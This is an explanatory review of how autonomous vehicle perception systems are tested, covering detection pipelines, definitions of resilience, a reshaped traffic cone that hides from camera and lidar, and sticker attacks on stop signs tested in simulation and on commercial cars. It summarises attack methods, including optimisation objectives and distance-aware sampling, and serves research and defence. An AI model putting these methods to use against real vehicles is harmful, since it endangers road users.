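# Testing the resilience of autonomous vehicle perception: adversarial objects, ordinary streets and real misjudgements

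## How an autonomous vehicle perceives the road, and what resilience means

An autonomous vehicle is a road vehicle that can drive itself for part or all of a trip. It carries cameras, laser scanners and radar, and its software uses their data to describe the surroundings, including where the road runs, what is on it and what colour the traffic light is. The sensors and this software make up the perception system. A misjudgement is a wrong output from this system that can change how the vehicle drives, such as a missed cyclist or a red light read as green.

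Engineers test perception systems by disturbing what the sensors pick up. Some use rain and fog, and others use objects or printed patterns designed to fool the software. Knowing roughly how these systems work makes it easier to judge the dispute over whether engineers have been choosing the right disturbances.

### A trash bin in the pipeline

Two open-source driving systems have published documentation detailed enough to trace how an autonomous car approaching a plastic trash bin beside a junction would perceive it. Apollo's *3D Obstacle Perception* describes an older design from the Chinese company Baidu, and Autoware's *Perception component reference implementation design* describes a current one.

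The car's sensors first record the bin as raw data. A camera captures its colour and outline. Lidar sends out laser pulses and measures the light that comes back to build a three-dimensional cloud of points. Radar uses radio waves and is good at measuring speed. It also works through the heavy rain, fog and dust that obscure a camera's view, according to *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), a post by the driverless-taxi company Waymo. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that sensors have a finite range, that some radar pulses never return and that objects hide one another. A parked van, for example, can block the sensors' view of the bin, so that the software never receives any data about it.

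Next, the software discards much of the data. Apollo keeps only the lidar points that fall inside the road and junctions on its stored map. This removes buildings, trees and any bin well back on the pavement, but not a bin that sticks out over the kerb. Autoware removes the ground and, in one branch of its pipeline, every point that matches a stored scan of the street. That branch could remove a bin that stood in the same spot during the scan, though other detectors might still find it.

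Detection finds objects among the remaining points. Apollo places the points on an overhead grid and computes eight figures for each cell, including the number of points, their mean height and how strongly they reflect the laser. A neural network, a program that has learned its task from examples, then estimates how likely each cell is to belong to an object and where that object's centre lies. Apollo discards cells that score below 0.5 and groups the rest into clusters. It also discards clusters with fewer than three points, so it can miss a distant bin because too few laser pulses hit it.

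Classification gives the cluster a label, which in Apollo's older design is vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or unknown. A bin should be labelled "unknown", but the network can easily mistake an upright object at the edge of the road for a pedestrian. In *Natural Adversaries*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2024) put everyday street objects in front of a later version of Apollo in a simulator. Apollo labelled bins as vehicles, bicycles or pedestrians, and sometimes merged two neighbouring bins into one object.

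Sensor fusion combines data from different sensors, so that a bin detected by both the camera and the lidar is treated as one object. A false match can merge the bin with a person standing behind it. Timing also causes problems. One of Autoware's optional camera-lidar detectors uses the last image from each camera even when that image is old. An earlier version of Autoware's merging step waited for the slower of two detectors and produced no output for a frame if either input was missing. The current version queues the results and publishes ten times a second, even if an input is missing.

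Tracking links detections from one moment to the next, so the software can recognise the bin as the same object and estimate its speed. The speed should be zero, but if the box around the bin jitters, the software may compute a small movement. Apollo guards against this by measuring the shift in several ways, and it also smooths the label over time. Smoothing removes flicker but doesn't correct a label that is consistently wrong. Tracking can also introduce errors after a correct detection. Koopman and Widen describe a driverless taxi that followed a long articulated bus. Its software detected both halves of the bus but tracked the front half and disregarded the back half, which the car then hit.

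Prediction estimates where each tracked object will go. Autoware bases the likely paths on the lanes in its map, so a bin mislabelled as a bicycle may get a path across the junction. Planning then picks the car's own route and speed, and the car waits for the bin to cross. The system-level effect of a perception error is how the whole vehicle behaves as a result. In most of the cases that Sun and colleagues found, the vehicle hesitated or failed to proceed.

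Autonomous vehicles use stored maps at nearly every step of perception. Autoware uses its map to filter points, supply lanes and determine where in the camera image to look for each traffic light. Waymo calls its map a "prior", an extra input alongside the sensors. Using it leaves more computing power for whatever is new, such as a detour or a temporary stop sign. But roads change, and software that relies on an outdated map will look for the light in the wrong place or discard the wrong points.

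This step-by-step pipeline simplifies how the newest systems work. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes one large model, trained as a whole, in which a fast part fuses the sensor data and a slower vision-language model, trained on images and text, interprets unusual scenes. Much of what passes between the parts is learned numerical code without labels such as "bin". But the model also outputs explicit objects and road layout, and a separate layer checks each planned path, so an engineer can still ask whether the model missed the bin or mislabelled it.

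### Errors without a broken part

These errors can all occur without a fault in the ordinary sense. The system can classify the bin as a pedestrian even when the lidar works and the code runs as written. ISO 21448, a safety standard for road vehicles, calls the underlying weakness a functional insufficiency, which is a limit of a system's design or performance that can cause harm even though no part is broken. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (Czarnecki and Kuwajima, 2023) gives two examples, a detector whose specified range is too short for the roads where it will be used and one that misses obstacles too often.

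A triggering condition is the circumstance on the road that turns such a weakness into hazardous behaviour. For a missed object, it includes the object and whatever helped to hide it, such as a dark bin in heavy rain. Its importance depends partly on exposure, which is how often vehicles meet the condition in real driving. Vehicles often pass bins at the kerb on collection day, but they will almost never meet a bin covered in a computed pattern unless someone puts it there.

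Developers also limit what a vehicle will face by defining an operational design domain, the roads, weather and other conditions in which they intend the system to work. A domain might be mapped city streets without snow, for example. Koopman and Widen argue that with no driver on board, the vehicle itself has to enforce that limit and respond safely when an unforeseen event pushes it outside the domain with little warning.

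### Resilience, and three neighbouring words

Suppose a detector correctly labels 98 of 100 street objects in dry weather, so its accuracy is 98%. Robustness is how little performance falls when the input is disturbed in a specified way. If rain lowers the detector's accuracy to 90%, it has lost eight points. A poor detector can still be very robust if its accuracy falls only from 60% to 59%. Reliability concerns performance over time. Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues define it as "continuity of correct service" in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, and the US standards institute NIST uses a definition that specifies a period and a set of conditions. A detector that works for a month and then fails for an hour has a reliability problem, even if its average accuracy is high.

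Resilience concerns the errors that remain, and researchers use the word in two ways. Sun and colleagues define a resilient perception system as one that is "not susceptible to critical misjudgements". The two wrong labels in the example above may have far more serious consequences if they belong to pedestrians than if they belong to shrubs.

The other sense comes from the study of dependable computing. Tsai and Hariri, in *Intelligent Obstacle Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles Under Security Threats*, define resilience as keeping essential functions when a system is partly compromised. They tampered with the software of a one-tenth-scale car so that it no longer stopped at stop signs. Their defence, which compares the software's files with stored fingerprints and switches to a verified backup when they differ, made the car stop again. Laprie, in *Dependability and Resilience of Computing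 Systems*, defines resilience more broadly, as dependability that persists through change, and uses "robustness" for dependability that persists against external faults. By that definition, much of what Sun and colleagues test would be robustness.

A road vehicle needs both kinds of resilience. Restoring a verified backup repairs a model whose file has been tampered with, but if the original model mislabels a trash bin, the restored copy will too. No perception system will avoid every critical misjudgement, so what happens after one also matters. Resilience here means the ability to avoid critical misjudgements under disturbance, and to notice, limit and recover from those that occur. For example, a car that mistakes a bin for a pedestrian, slows down, gets a better view and drives on has recovered from a misjudgement it failed to avoid.

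The definitions are harder to apply when a wrong output causes no harm, as when the software misses the bin but the car passes it safely in another lane. Czarnecki and Kuwajima note that even when an obstacle is straight ahead, missing it in one frame may do no harm, because the car can make up for it by braking harder, while a persistent miss ends in a collision. So a test that counts every missed object equally will overstate the danger. It may still be a useful warning, because the same detector could miss the same bin after the wind has rolled it into the road.

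Or say a child steps out near the bin and the system correctly detects the child 12 metres ahead. At 50 kilometres an hour, a car braking hard, at 7 metres per second squared, needs about 14 metres to stop. An accuracy score would count this detection as a success. Laprie would class it as a timing failure, because the information is correct but arrives too late. But if the bin hid the child until that moment, the perception system made no error and the car was going too fast for what it could see.

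A traffic cone is the hardest case because a car may detect it, locate it to the centimetre, steer round it, and so enter the lane that the cone was there to close. Autoware's documentation correctly lists construction cones among the static obstacles to avoid, but leaves out what a row of them means. Koopman and Widen report a robotaxi that drove through a construction zone and got stuck in wet concrete. Waymo gives the example of a burning vehicle with a clear lane beside it, where the car should turn round or go another way although there is room to pass. The company uses its vision-language model to interpret such scenes. Whether such an error counts as a perception failure depends on what the perception system is meant to do. If its job includes reporting which lanes are open, then reporting a closed lane as open is a misread signal, and if nobody gave it that job, the specification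 is incomplete. Either way, a test that scores only detected objects will not find the problem.

### The claim about unrealistic tests

An adversarial object is a physical object whose shape, surface or position someone has chosen to cause a misjudgement, such as a cone reshaped so that detectors miss it. An adversarial patch is a printed pattern computed to mislead a detector or classifier, for instance a sticker for a stop sign. Computing the pattern often relies on white-box access, which lets the tester inspect the model's internals and work out how each change to the image affects the result. A black-box tester sees only the model's outputs and works by trial and error, for example by moving a bin, checking how the model labels it, and moving it again. Attackers' knowledge is one of the headings in NIST's (2025) taxonomy of attacks on machine learning.

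A natural scenario contains only ordinary objects, placed as public guidelines allow, so a bin may stand at the roadside but may not block the lane. Testers can run such scenarios as closed-loop tests, in which the vehicle's actions change what it senses next. If the simulated car brakes, the bin stays in view for longer and the software gets another chance to label it. A replayed recording doesn't respond to the car's actions, so it is a poor test of whether the software can recover from a mistake.

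Sun and colleagues complain that existing tests "usually focus on adversarial objects with conspicuous shapes or patches". They consider these objects unrealistic because they look unnatural and because making them relies on white-box knowledge. Their full argument is that tests miss the misjudgements that happen on real roads because they concentrate on such objects. This argument depends on four premises, each of which could be false independently of the others.

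1. Published tests mostly use specially made objects or patches. Sun and colleagues compare their method with seven earlier attacks, and five of the seven need a patch or an altered shape. The same five need white-box access. But they picked the seven, and they also cite a long list of tests that change only how other vehicles and pedestrians behave. The premise looks safer for attacks on perception than for the testing of autonomous vehicles in general.

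2. Vehicles will hardly ever meet such objects. This is a premise about exposure, and neither odd looks nor white-box design quite establishes it. Someone could compute an object with full access to a model and then hand copies to people who have none. Low exposure in ordinary traffic is also little comfort if an attacker can choose the junction.

3. The misjudgements on public roads have other causes, such as closed lanes, smoke or a person pushing a bicycle. Crash reports and recall files can test this, with the catch that they mostly record errors that had consequences and that somebody noticed.

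4. Tests with made objects do not reveal the weaknesses behind those real misjudgements. The word "so" in the charge depends on this one. A reshaped cone and a rain-soaked bin might both go missing because they return too few laser points, and then the strange test would have given warning of the ordinary failure. If the car detected every cone perfectly and drove into the closed lane anyway, no reshaped cone would have helped.

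## A traffic cone reshaped to be invisible to camera and lidar

Cao, Wang and colleagues gave a traffic cone a slightly battered shape that made the Apollo driving system miss it with both camera and lidar (*Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, 2021). In a simulator, the car drove into the cone every time. Sun and colleagues consider this kind of object unrealistic, but the cone is more realistic in some ways than in others.

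### Why two sensors seemed safer than one

Earlier attacks on driving perception each targeted a single sensor. A sticker on a sign changes the colours in the camera image but not the sign's shape, so the lidar points barely move. Other researchers had fooled lidar by firing laser pulses at it, but nobody had shown that the same lasers could mislead a camera's detection software.

Several security papers had recommended sensor fusion as a general defence, because if the camera misses an obstacle that the lidar detects, a rule for combining the two can still register the obstacle. The recommendation assumes that an attacker can't disturb every sensor at once. That would be hard with separate tools for the camera and the lidar, because the attacker would have to pay for both and synchronise them precisely.

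Cao and colleagues noticed that changing the shape of a single stationary object on the road can disturb both the camera and the lidar. Moving part of a cone's surface by a centimetre or two makes the laser pulses bounce back from slightly different points and also changes the pixels in the camera image.

### What the computer searched for

The team started with a digital model of an ordinary cone, one metre high, whose surface was a mesh of corner points joined by flat faces. The software could move only the corner points. The team did not change the colours because a strange pattern would have attracted attention.

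For each trial shape, the software worked out what a lidar and a camera would record if the cone stood on a real stretch of road. It then passed these made-up recordings to the two detection networks, one for each sensor. Each network produces a confidence value, a figure for how sure it is that an object is there. The search looked for the shape with the lowest value of

average over positions of (lidar confidence + camera confidence) + λ × surface penalty

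while moving no corner point more than 2 centimetres along any axis. The average covers many distances and angles because a car sees the cone from a changing position as it approaches, and a shape that works from only one spot would give the car time to brake. The surface penalty keeps the cone smooth enough to print and stops it from sinking into the road, and λ sets how much that matters compared with staying hidden.

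Apollo combines its sensors' outputs using fixed rules that determine which sensor takes priority. Because the team lowered both confidence values, the details of those rules didn't matter. No rule can restore an object that neither network has detected. The values only have to fall below the threshold for keeping a detection, not all the way to zero.

The search needs white-box access to calculate which small movement of each corner point lowers the confidence most. Apollo's overhead grid initially prevented this calculation because a laser point is either inside a cell or outside it, so a tiny movement usually changes nothing until the point jumps to the next cell. The team replaced the jump with a steep but smooth curve, which made the calculation possible. An evolutionary search without this step hid the cone in only 9 of 100 scenes, even after trying twice as many shapes.

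### What happened in simulation and with printed objects

The first tests used 100 road scenes from KITTI, a public set of recordings from real drives. The team digitally added the objects to the recordings 7 metres ahead of the car, which they took as the braking distance at 25 miles an hour. They chose scenes in which the software always detected the ordinary versions. In all 100 scenes, the software missed the reshaped cone and a reshaped bench in both the camera and lidar data. It missed a reshaped toy car in 91 to 97 scenes, depending on which pair of detection networks it used. With a limit of half a centimetre instead of two, it still missed the cone in 76 scenes.

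The cone's specific shape mattered far more than the amount of damage. When the team moved the corner points about as far on average but in random directions, both sensors missed the cone in only 8 scenes out of 100.

To test the effect on the whole driving system, Cao and colleagues placed each cone in the middle of a single-lane road in a simulator and had Apollo drive towards it at 30 kilometres an hour. Apollo stopped for the ordinary cone in all 100 runs and hit the reshaped one in all 100. The runs repeated one scene with small differences in timing and path, so they show that the failure is consistent in that scene but are much weaker evidence about other roads.

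The paper has less physical evidence than its title suggests. Early in the project, the team drove a car with a high-end lidar around two 75-centimetre cubes, one plain and one reshaped. An older Apollo network detected the plain cube in 84 of 99 lidar frames and the reshaped one in 1 of 108. The test did not cover cameras, and the team then lost access to the car.

The team tested the printed cone only in miniature, at less than a sixth of full size, on a paper road in front of a phone camera and a smaller lidar. Apollo's networks detected the ordinary cone at 19 of 20 positions and the reshaped one at 2. At full scale, those positions would be 3 to 3.5 metres from the sensors, too close for a car travelling at 25 miles an hour to stop. The test confirms that a printed shape can fool a real camera and a real lidar together, but not that the printed cone would stay hidden at distances where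 braking could still help. Cost and safety concerns kept the team from driving a real automated car at a full-size cone.

### Related tests and their share of the literature

Researchers have tried many other surfaces. *Searching Realistic-Looking Adversarial Objects For Autonomous Driving Systems* (Sun and Zhu, 2024) cites work by Patel and colleagues on roadside billboards with adaptive pictures that override a driving system. *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), a survey of attacks on vehicle perception, includes patches on the road surface that make a car misread its lane. In *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) altered the image of the car ahead and fed the result to OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system.

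| Test | What the tester alters | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Reshaped cone (Cao and colleagues) | The shape of a cone, bench or toy car | Full access to both detection networks, and recordings of the road |
| Billboard patch (cited by Sun and Zhu) | The picture on a roadside billboard | A driving model to compute the picture against; Sun and Zhu do not say whose |
| Road-surface patch (surveyed by Khan and colleagues) | The look of the road surface or its markings | Outputs only, in Khan and colleagues' classification |
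| Patch on a leading vehicle (Chen and colleagues) | The pixels covering the car ahead in recorded video | Full access to the model for the strongest attack, and control of the video |

As with the cone, Chen and colleagues found that computed changes had a larger effect than random ones. For cars less than 20 metres ahead, random noise shifted OpenPilot's distance estimate by 0.3 metres on average, while the strongest computed patch shifted it by more than 34 metres. But they edited the patch into video and never printed it, so reproducing the result with a physical patch on a car would take further work.

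Khan and colleagues surveyed 48 peer-reviewed studies from 2019 to 2025. In 41 of them the attacker manipulates what the sensors receive, and most authors worked with stored datasets or simulators. The survey's table of attacks labels about 18 studies as using patches or other specially made objects, and only three as using plain physical objects. About 19 are labelled as signal spoofing, in which the attacker interferes with a sensor directly, for instance with lasers or radio waves.

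Patches and altered shapes make up a large part of the research on attacks, but signal spoofing is just as common, so the survey only partly supports the claim that published tests mostly use specially made objects. Khan and colleagues also searched only for attacks, which leaves out ordinary testing such as driving a car through rain for a month. Their figures therefore can't be used to work out what share of all vehicle testing these studies represent.

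Research on the weakness that the cone exposed has moved slowly. Only 6 of the 48 studies attack the fusion step, while 16 propose fusion as a defence, often without evidence that it would withstand a coordinated attack. Cao and colleagues suggested that adding radar might help, but Khan and colleagues describe a later attack by Zhu and colleagues in which objects disturb lidar, camera and radar together.

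The systems that researchers attack have changed more. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) describes attacks on complete driving programs in a simulator, scored by how much of the route the car finishes and how often it leaves its lane. *PhysPatch*, by Guo, Jia and colleagues, uses physical patches to attack driving systems built on large models that handle both images and text. Cao and colleagues tested the cone on an earlier generation of software, which joined separate camera and lidar networks with fixed rules, and left systems that learn how to fuse their sensors for later work. Their result can't be assumed to hold for a single trained model like Waymo's without new tests.

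### Four meanings of "unrealistic"

People who call a test object unrealistic may mean that it looks odd or stands where no such object would. They may also mean that making it takes knowledge an attacker wouldn't have, or that vehicles will almost never encounter one. An object can be realistic in one of these senses and very unrealistic in another.

Cao and colleagues showed pictures to 105 people with driving experience, and about 60% accepted the reshaped cone as a valid traffic cone. The ordinary cone scored about the same, and two cones with ordinary breakage scored lower. The comparison is fair, but the standard was low, since about 40% of participants rejected even the undamaged cone. Cao and colleagues suspect this was because the computer-drawn cones didn't match the photographs behind them.

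Instead of testing people, many researchers use a formula that measures how much an altered image differs from the original. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Avara*, checked several such formulas against people's reactions. They put 89 participants in a self-driving car in virtual reality that passed a normal stop sign, a dirty one and one altered to fool detection software, and tracked where they looked. On average, participants looked at the altered signs more than twice as long as the dirty ones. Participants also rated the altered signs as more abnormal, at 3.6 versus 2.3 on a five-point scale.

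The formulas predicted these reactions poorly. One that adds up the changes to all the pixels had a correlation of 0.43 with participants' decisions to take over the driving. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match, and 0 would mean no relationship. The same formula had a slightly negative correlation with how long participants looked. A formula based on the structure of the image had a correlation of about 0.13 with both.

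In the experiment, the altered sign always came last and the car always drove through it, so some participants may have stared at the sign because the car wasn't slowing down. The study also covered only stop signs, but it still gives good reason to distrust a claim of stealth that rests on a formula alone. The 2-centimetre limit on the cone describes its geometry and doesn't establish whether a passing driver would notice the dents.

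Sun and Zhu tried to build visual realism into the search. They proposed a "Judge", a model that rates the object's realism from 0 (wholly unreal) to 1 (fully realistic), averaged over the drive. The search would then minimise the attack's objective function divided by this score, which would penalise an object that threw the car off course but looked absurd.

Sun and Zhu tried out two general-purpose models, GPT-4 Vision and Gemini Pro, as judges by having them score four pictures. Both accepted an ordinary street light, but GPT-4 gave a stop sign with blackened lettering 0.675 while Gemini gave it a perfect 1, and they gave a rainbow-coloured car 0.43 and 0 respectively. GPT-4 also mistook a patterned fire hydrant for a traffic cone. Newer models might agree more often, but the method remains a proposal because Sun and Zhu never generated an object with it.

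Their scoring rules also show the problem with combining several kinds of realism into one number. Colour counts for half of the score, and how often the object appears in real life counts for 15%. One of the worked examples they gave the models is a pedestrian who is entirely blue, including the skin. It gets 1 out of 10 for frequency but a final score of 0.785. A search guided by this judge could settle on an object that looks acceptable but that no vehicle will ever encounter.

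The cone's position is harder to assess than its looks. Cao and colleagues put it in the centre of the car's lane and rightly argue that cones can legitimately stand in the roadway, which makes a cone a better choice than a bench. But road crews usually set out several cones, so a single one in the middle of an otherwise open lane is more likely to be a stray. The placement is unusual but fair, because a car should be able to cope with a stray cone.

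A more serious problem is that the attacker needs the complete detection networks, plus camera and lidar recordings of the road where the cone will stand. Anyone can download Apollo's software. Cao and colleagues point out that other researchers had already reverse-engineered Tesla's Autopilot, so a determined attacker might be able to buy or rent a car and do the same to a commercial system.

An attacker could also design the object on one system and hope that it works on another. Toy cars designed to fool one pair of lidar and camera networks fooled the other pairs about 75% of the time. But the team combined only two lidar networks with two camera networks, so most of the other pairs shared a network with the original. Both lidar networks also came from Apollo. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether a cone designed on Apollo would fool a car from a company that keeps its software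 private.

Ordinary wear seems unlikely to produce such a cone. Apollo detected both of the ordinarily broken cones from the picture survey, and random dents, which only roughly approximate wear, hid the cone in 8 scenes out of 100. Without an attacker, then, vehicles would almost never meet such a cone, and the complaint of unrealism is right on this point.

### The knocked-over stop sign

Three years before the cone, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) made a broader complaint about work of this kind in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. They looked at papers that propose defences against adversarial inputs and justify them as security work. Well over fifty of these papers followed much the same rules. The attacker receives a random image and may change it only very slightly, and the defender wins if the model still classifies it correctly.

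Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real attacker who would have to obey such rules and found no convincing case. Spammers write their messages from scratch. People who stream pirated boxing matches crop the picture heavily, and their viewers don't mind. Someone who wanted cars to miss a stop sign could put a bag over it or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light and from any angle. Signs also blow over in the wind, so the designers of a self-driving car have to deal with missing signs whether or not anyone attacks them.

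They also described the test set attack, in which the attacker changes nothing and waits for the model to make an ordinary mistake. Many defences make a model steadier against tiny changes but less accurate on normal images, which leaves it more exposed to this attack. The same trade-off appears with the cone. Cao and colleagues found that smoothing the sensor data cut the attack's success from 100% to 66% without harming detection of ordinary cones. When they degraded the data further, the software started to miss ordinary cones too, which probably makes a car more dangerous even if it detects more of the sabotaged ones.

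Part of this criticism doesn't apply to the cone. The proposed attack has a specific attacker, object and crash, and the cone only has to pass for a worn one, not an exact copy of the original. The objection about effort still applies, because a person who wants to wreck a car has easier methods than optimising a mesh against two neural networks. But the cone singles out automated vehicles, since a human driver would see it and steer round it. Experiments on perception can't show whether any criminal wants that badly enough to do the work.

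The best reply to Gilmer and colleagues comes from one of their own co-authors, Ian Goodfellow, who disagreed with the others about how to count errors. How often a model goes wrong on typical inputs matters for ordinary performance, but Goodfellow argued that for security it matters more whether an error is easy to find, happens every time and also occurs in other models. An attacker can easily produce an error on demand even if it is vanishingly rare among all possible inputs.

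Random dents hid the traffic cone in 8 of 100 scenes, too few for anyone to plan a crash around, while the computed shape hid it in all 100. Testing only random or everyday damage would have revealed occasional misses, but not that a shape could be designed to cause them reliably.

Goodfellow also suggested deciding how much this should count by estimating how often an attacker will be present. In one comparison of image classifiers, the hardened model was the better choice only if attackers supplied at least 7.1% of the inputs. That threshold doesn't transfer to cars, because it treats all errors as equally bad and a collision is far worse than a mislabelled picture. But a vehicle developer faces the same calculation, and the share of sabotaged objects in ordinary traffic is surely far below 7%. Unless the harm per attack is very large, that is a reason not to give up much everyday accuracy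 to defend against the cone.

Worst-case inputs also matter for a reason that doesn't depend on attackers. Gilmer and colleagues concede that "errors found by adversaries solving an optimization problem are still just errors". In this case the error contradicted the belief that if one sensor misses an obstacle, the other will catch it. Because that belief covers every possible obstacle, a single counterexample disproves it, however rare or contrived.

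Engineers can also use ordinary objects to check whether the two sensors tend to miss the same things. Suppose a camera and a lidar each miss 1 cone in 100. If their misses are independent, both will miss about 1 cone in 10,000, and fusion has made the car much safer. If they tend to miss the same cones, both could miss as many as 1 in 100, and the second sensor has added almost nothing. Separate accuracy scores for the two sensors can't distinguish these cases, so a tester has to count the objects that both missed.

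## Altered stop signs tested on whole driving systems and commercial cars

The best-known attack on a car's vision puts a few black and white stickers on a stop sign. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) computed the stickers so that a neural network would classify the sign as a 45 mph speed limit sign. The network did so in all of the lab images, taken at 15 combinations of distance and angle, and in 84.8% of the frames from a moving car.

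Eykholt and colleagues used the car only to carry the camera. A person drove it at up to 20 miles an hour with a phone mounted on it, and the team later ran the frames through a classifier they had built, which sorts pictures into 17 types of American sign. They cropped each picture by hand, so the classifier never had to find the sign in a street scene. With looser, partly random crops, it classified 70% of the images as a speed limit sign. The team expected a real vehicle to combine the results from several frames by vote before acting.

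*Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018), a follow-up by much the same team, moved on to detectors, which have to find the sign in the whole image. In a lab video, the YOLO v2 detector missed altered stop signs in more than 85% of frames. The result was still a count of frames and did not show whether a car would have driven through the junction.

### From missed frames to missed stops

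Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, found that researchers who hid objects from detectors had never tested this. Wang's team tried three published attack methods, including the stickers, on three versions of YOLO, a detector built for speed, and on Faster R-CNN, which is slower but usually more accurate.

The team printed the altered signs at full size, stood them at the roadside and filmed them with a phone at distances from 45 metres down to 4 metres. They divided this range into nine bands and measured how often each detector found the sign in each band.

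They then ran a closed-loop test in a simulator. The simulator supplied the location of each stop sign, and the team randomly discarded these detections at the rate the real detector had missed the printed sign at that distance. The rest of the system was working driving software, with a tracker, a planner from Apollo and a speed controller from OpenPilot. The car approached the sign ten times at each of three speeds, 25, 30 and 35 miles an hour, and the team counted a run as a violation if the car crossed the stop line.

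The most effective attack made the detector miss the sign in 71.2% of frames on average. But the car still stopped for every altered sign at the speeds where it reliably stopped for an ordinary one.

The way the team calculated the average explains part of this. YOLO v2 couldn't detect even an ordinary stop sign from more than 20 metres away, so the stickers scored 100% in five distance bands where the detector would have missed the sign anyway. Scored in the same way, the ordinary sign gets about 66%, so the stickers added only about five points. Between 10 and 20 metres, the detector found the stickered sign slightly more often than the plain one. Eykholt and colleagues had avoided this problem by counting only the positions from which the classifier read the clean sign correctly.

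### How tracking absorbs missed detections

The tracker explains most of the rest. With Apollo's settings, it starts following an object after four consecutive detections and drops it only after six consecutive misses.

At 30 miles an hour, a car needs about 15 metres to stop, so it has to be tracking a stop sign before it gets that close. Wang and colleagues found that YOLO v3 missed one of the altered signs they tested in 9.6% of frames between 20 and 15 metres away. At 20 frames a second, the car moves 67 centimetres between frames and captures about seven frames over those 5 metres.

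If the tracker is already following the sign, it will lose it only after six misses in a row. The probability of six particular frames all being misses is

0.096⁶ ≈ 0.0000008

or less than one in a million. If the tracker isn't following the sign yet, it needs four detections in a row, and it has about an 86% chance of getting them within these seven frames. Otherwise, it will probably pick up the sign a few metres late.

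The chance of six misses in a row rises sharply at high miss rates, from 1.6% when the detector misses half of all frames to 69% when it misses 94%. Tracking therefore almost eliminates failures when the miss rate is moderate but does little when the detector misses nearly every frame. An attack that causes a 50% miss rate on average could be harmless if the misses are spread evenly, or it could make the car run the sign if they all fall just before the braking point.

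This calculation assumes that misses in different frames are independent, and so did the simulation, which discarded detections at random. Real misses probably come in runs, because neighbouring frames look almost the same. A real tracker could therefore lose the sign more often than the simulated one did, so the finding of no violations may understate the risk.

The finding also depends on how hard the car brakes. At 35 miles an hour, a car braking at 6 metres per second squared needs about 20 metres to stop, and the original attack on YOLO v5 never made the car cross the stop line. At a gentler 3.4 metres per second squared, it needs 36 metres, and the detector never found the altered sign from that far away. The car then crossed the line in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and in 50% with those of an earlier version of Autoware.

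### Attacks designed around the braking distance

Wang and colleagues then used what they had learned to build better attacks. An attacker computes a pattern by testing it on images of the sign at many sizes, and earlier researchers had drawn these sizes evenly from a range. A moving car sees something different. A sign of width L at distance D has a width in the image of

s = f × L / D

where f is the camera's focal length. At a steady speed, the car spends the same time on each metre of road, so the number of frames in which the sign has roughly width s is proportional to 1/s². A sign 50 pixels wide is therefore four times as common as one 100 pixels wide. By sampling evenly, earlier researchers had put too much effort into close-ups, which the car sees only when it is nearly at the sign.

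The team drew the sizes in these proportions instead. They also left out distances at which the car could no longer stop in time or the detector would miss even an ordinary sign. With both changes, attacks that had never caused a violation nearly always caused one at certain speeds.

| Detector attacked | Speed | Frames missed, original attack | Violations, original attack | Frames missed, redesigned attack | Violations, redesigned attack |
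|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2 | 25 mph | 71.2% | 0% | 87.8% | 100% |
| YOLO v3 | 30 mph | 53.3% | 0% | 70.4% | 100% |
| YOLO v5 | 35 mph | 41.0% | 0% | 62.3% | 100% |

The redesigned attack on YOLO v5 had a lower frame score than the original stickers on YOLO v2, but it caused a violation in every run, while the stickers caused none. The redesigned attacks worked less well at lower speeds, where the car needs less room to stop. At 25 mph, the attack on YOLO v3 succeeded in 40% of runs, and the one on YOLO v5 in only 10%, even after a further adjustment.

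Wang and colleagues' summary that no representative earlier attack had any system-level effect holds only for stop signs. They also simulated a pedestrian wearing a T-shirt with a published adversarial pattern. Even without the redesign, the car hit the pedestrian in about 47% of runs, averaged over three detectors and three speeds. Some attacks on other parts of the system also affect driving. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites work by Sato and colleagues in which patches on the road surface made a lane-centring system steer the car out of its lane before a driver could react. The 2026 paper gives the gap between component scores and vehicle behaviour as a central reason for running closed-loop tests on hardware.

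Like the reshaped cone, the redesigned attacks relied on white-box access, meaning knowledge of the target system's internals, so they are weak evidence about commercial cars. The simulated car also used only a camera to detect the sign.

### Four cars on the roof of a car park

Wang and several of the same colleagues next tested commercial cars. For *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), they borrowed or rented four models from 2023 and 2024. They name five candidates, the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson, but don't say which four they used. All four cars have a traffic sign recognition system, which detects signs with a camera and displays them to the driver.

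Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed limits, with one car doing both, making five functions to test. The team computed hiding patterns with three published methods, each on two publicly available detectors, and tried the resulting signs on the cars as black boxes. Across the five functions this gave 30 combinations, and the team tested each in three drives at 5 miles an hour on the roof of a car park. An attack counted as successful if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it.

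Two of the 30 combinations succeeded in all three runs and the other 28 failed every time, an overall success rate of 6.67%. In the original papers, patterns computed on one model had fooled other models 51.6% of the time on average. Both successes were against stop sign recognition on the car that recognised both types of sign, where the success rate was 100%. The same methods failed to hide speed limit signs from that car. The method with the highest published score, 89.8%, failed on every car, although its inventors had reported success against an unnamed commercial vehicle.

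Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. This estimate is too high because they added up the sales of all five brands, including the one they didn't test, and assumed that one model represents everything else its brand sells.

The test also checked only the dashboard display. A missing symbol matters to a driver who relies on it, but the team didn't measure whether any car braked, and none of these cars is a driverless taxi. The results are more informative than a score on individual frames, but less informative than a closed-loop test would be.

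### Signs that stay in memory

To find out why so many attacks failed, the team parked each car, showed it an ordinary sign for one or three seconds, and then hid the sign. After 20, 40 or 60 seconds, they drove past the place where it had stood. Three of the four cars still treated the sign as present until they had passed that spot. The signs were put up only for the test, so the cars couldn't have got them from a stored map.

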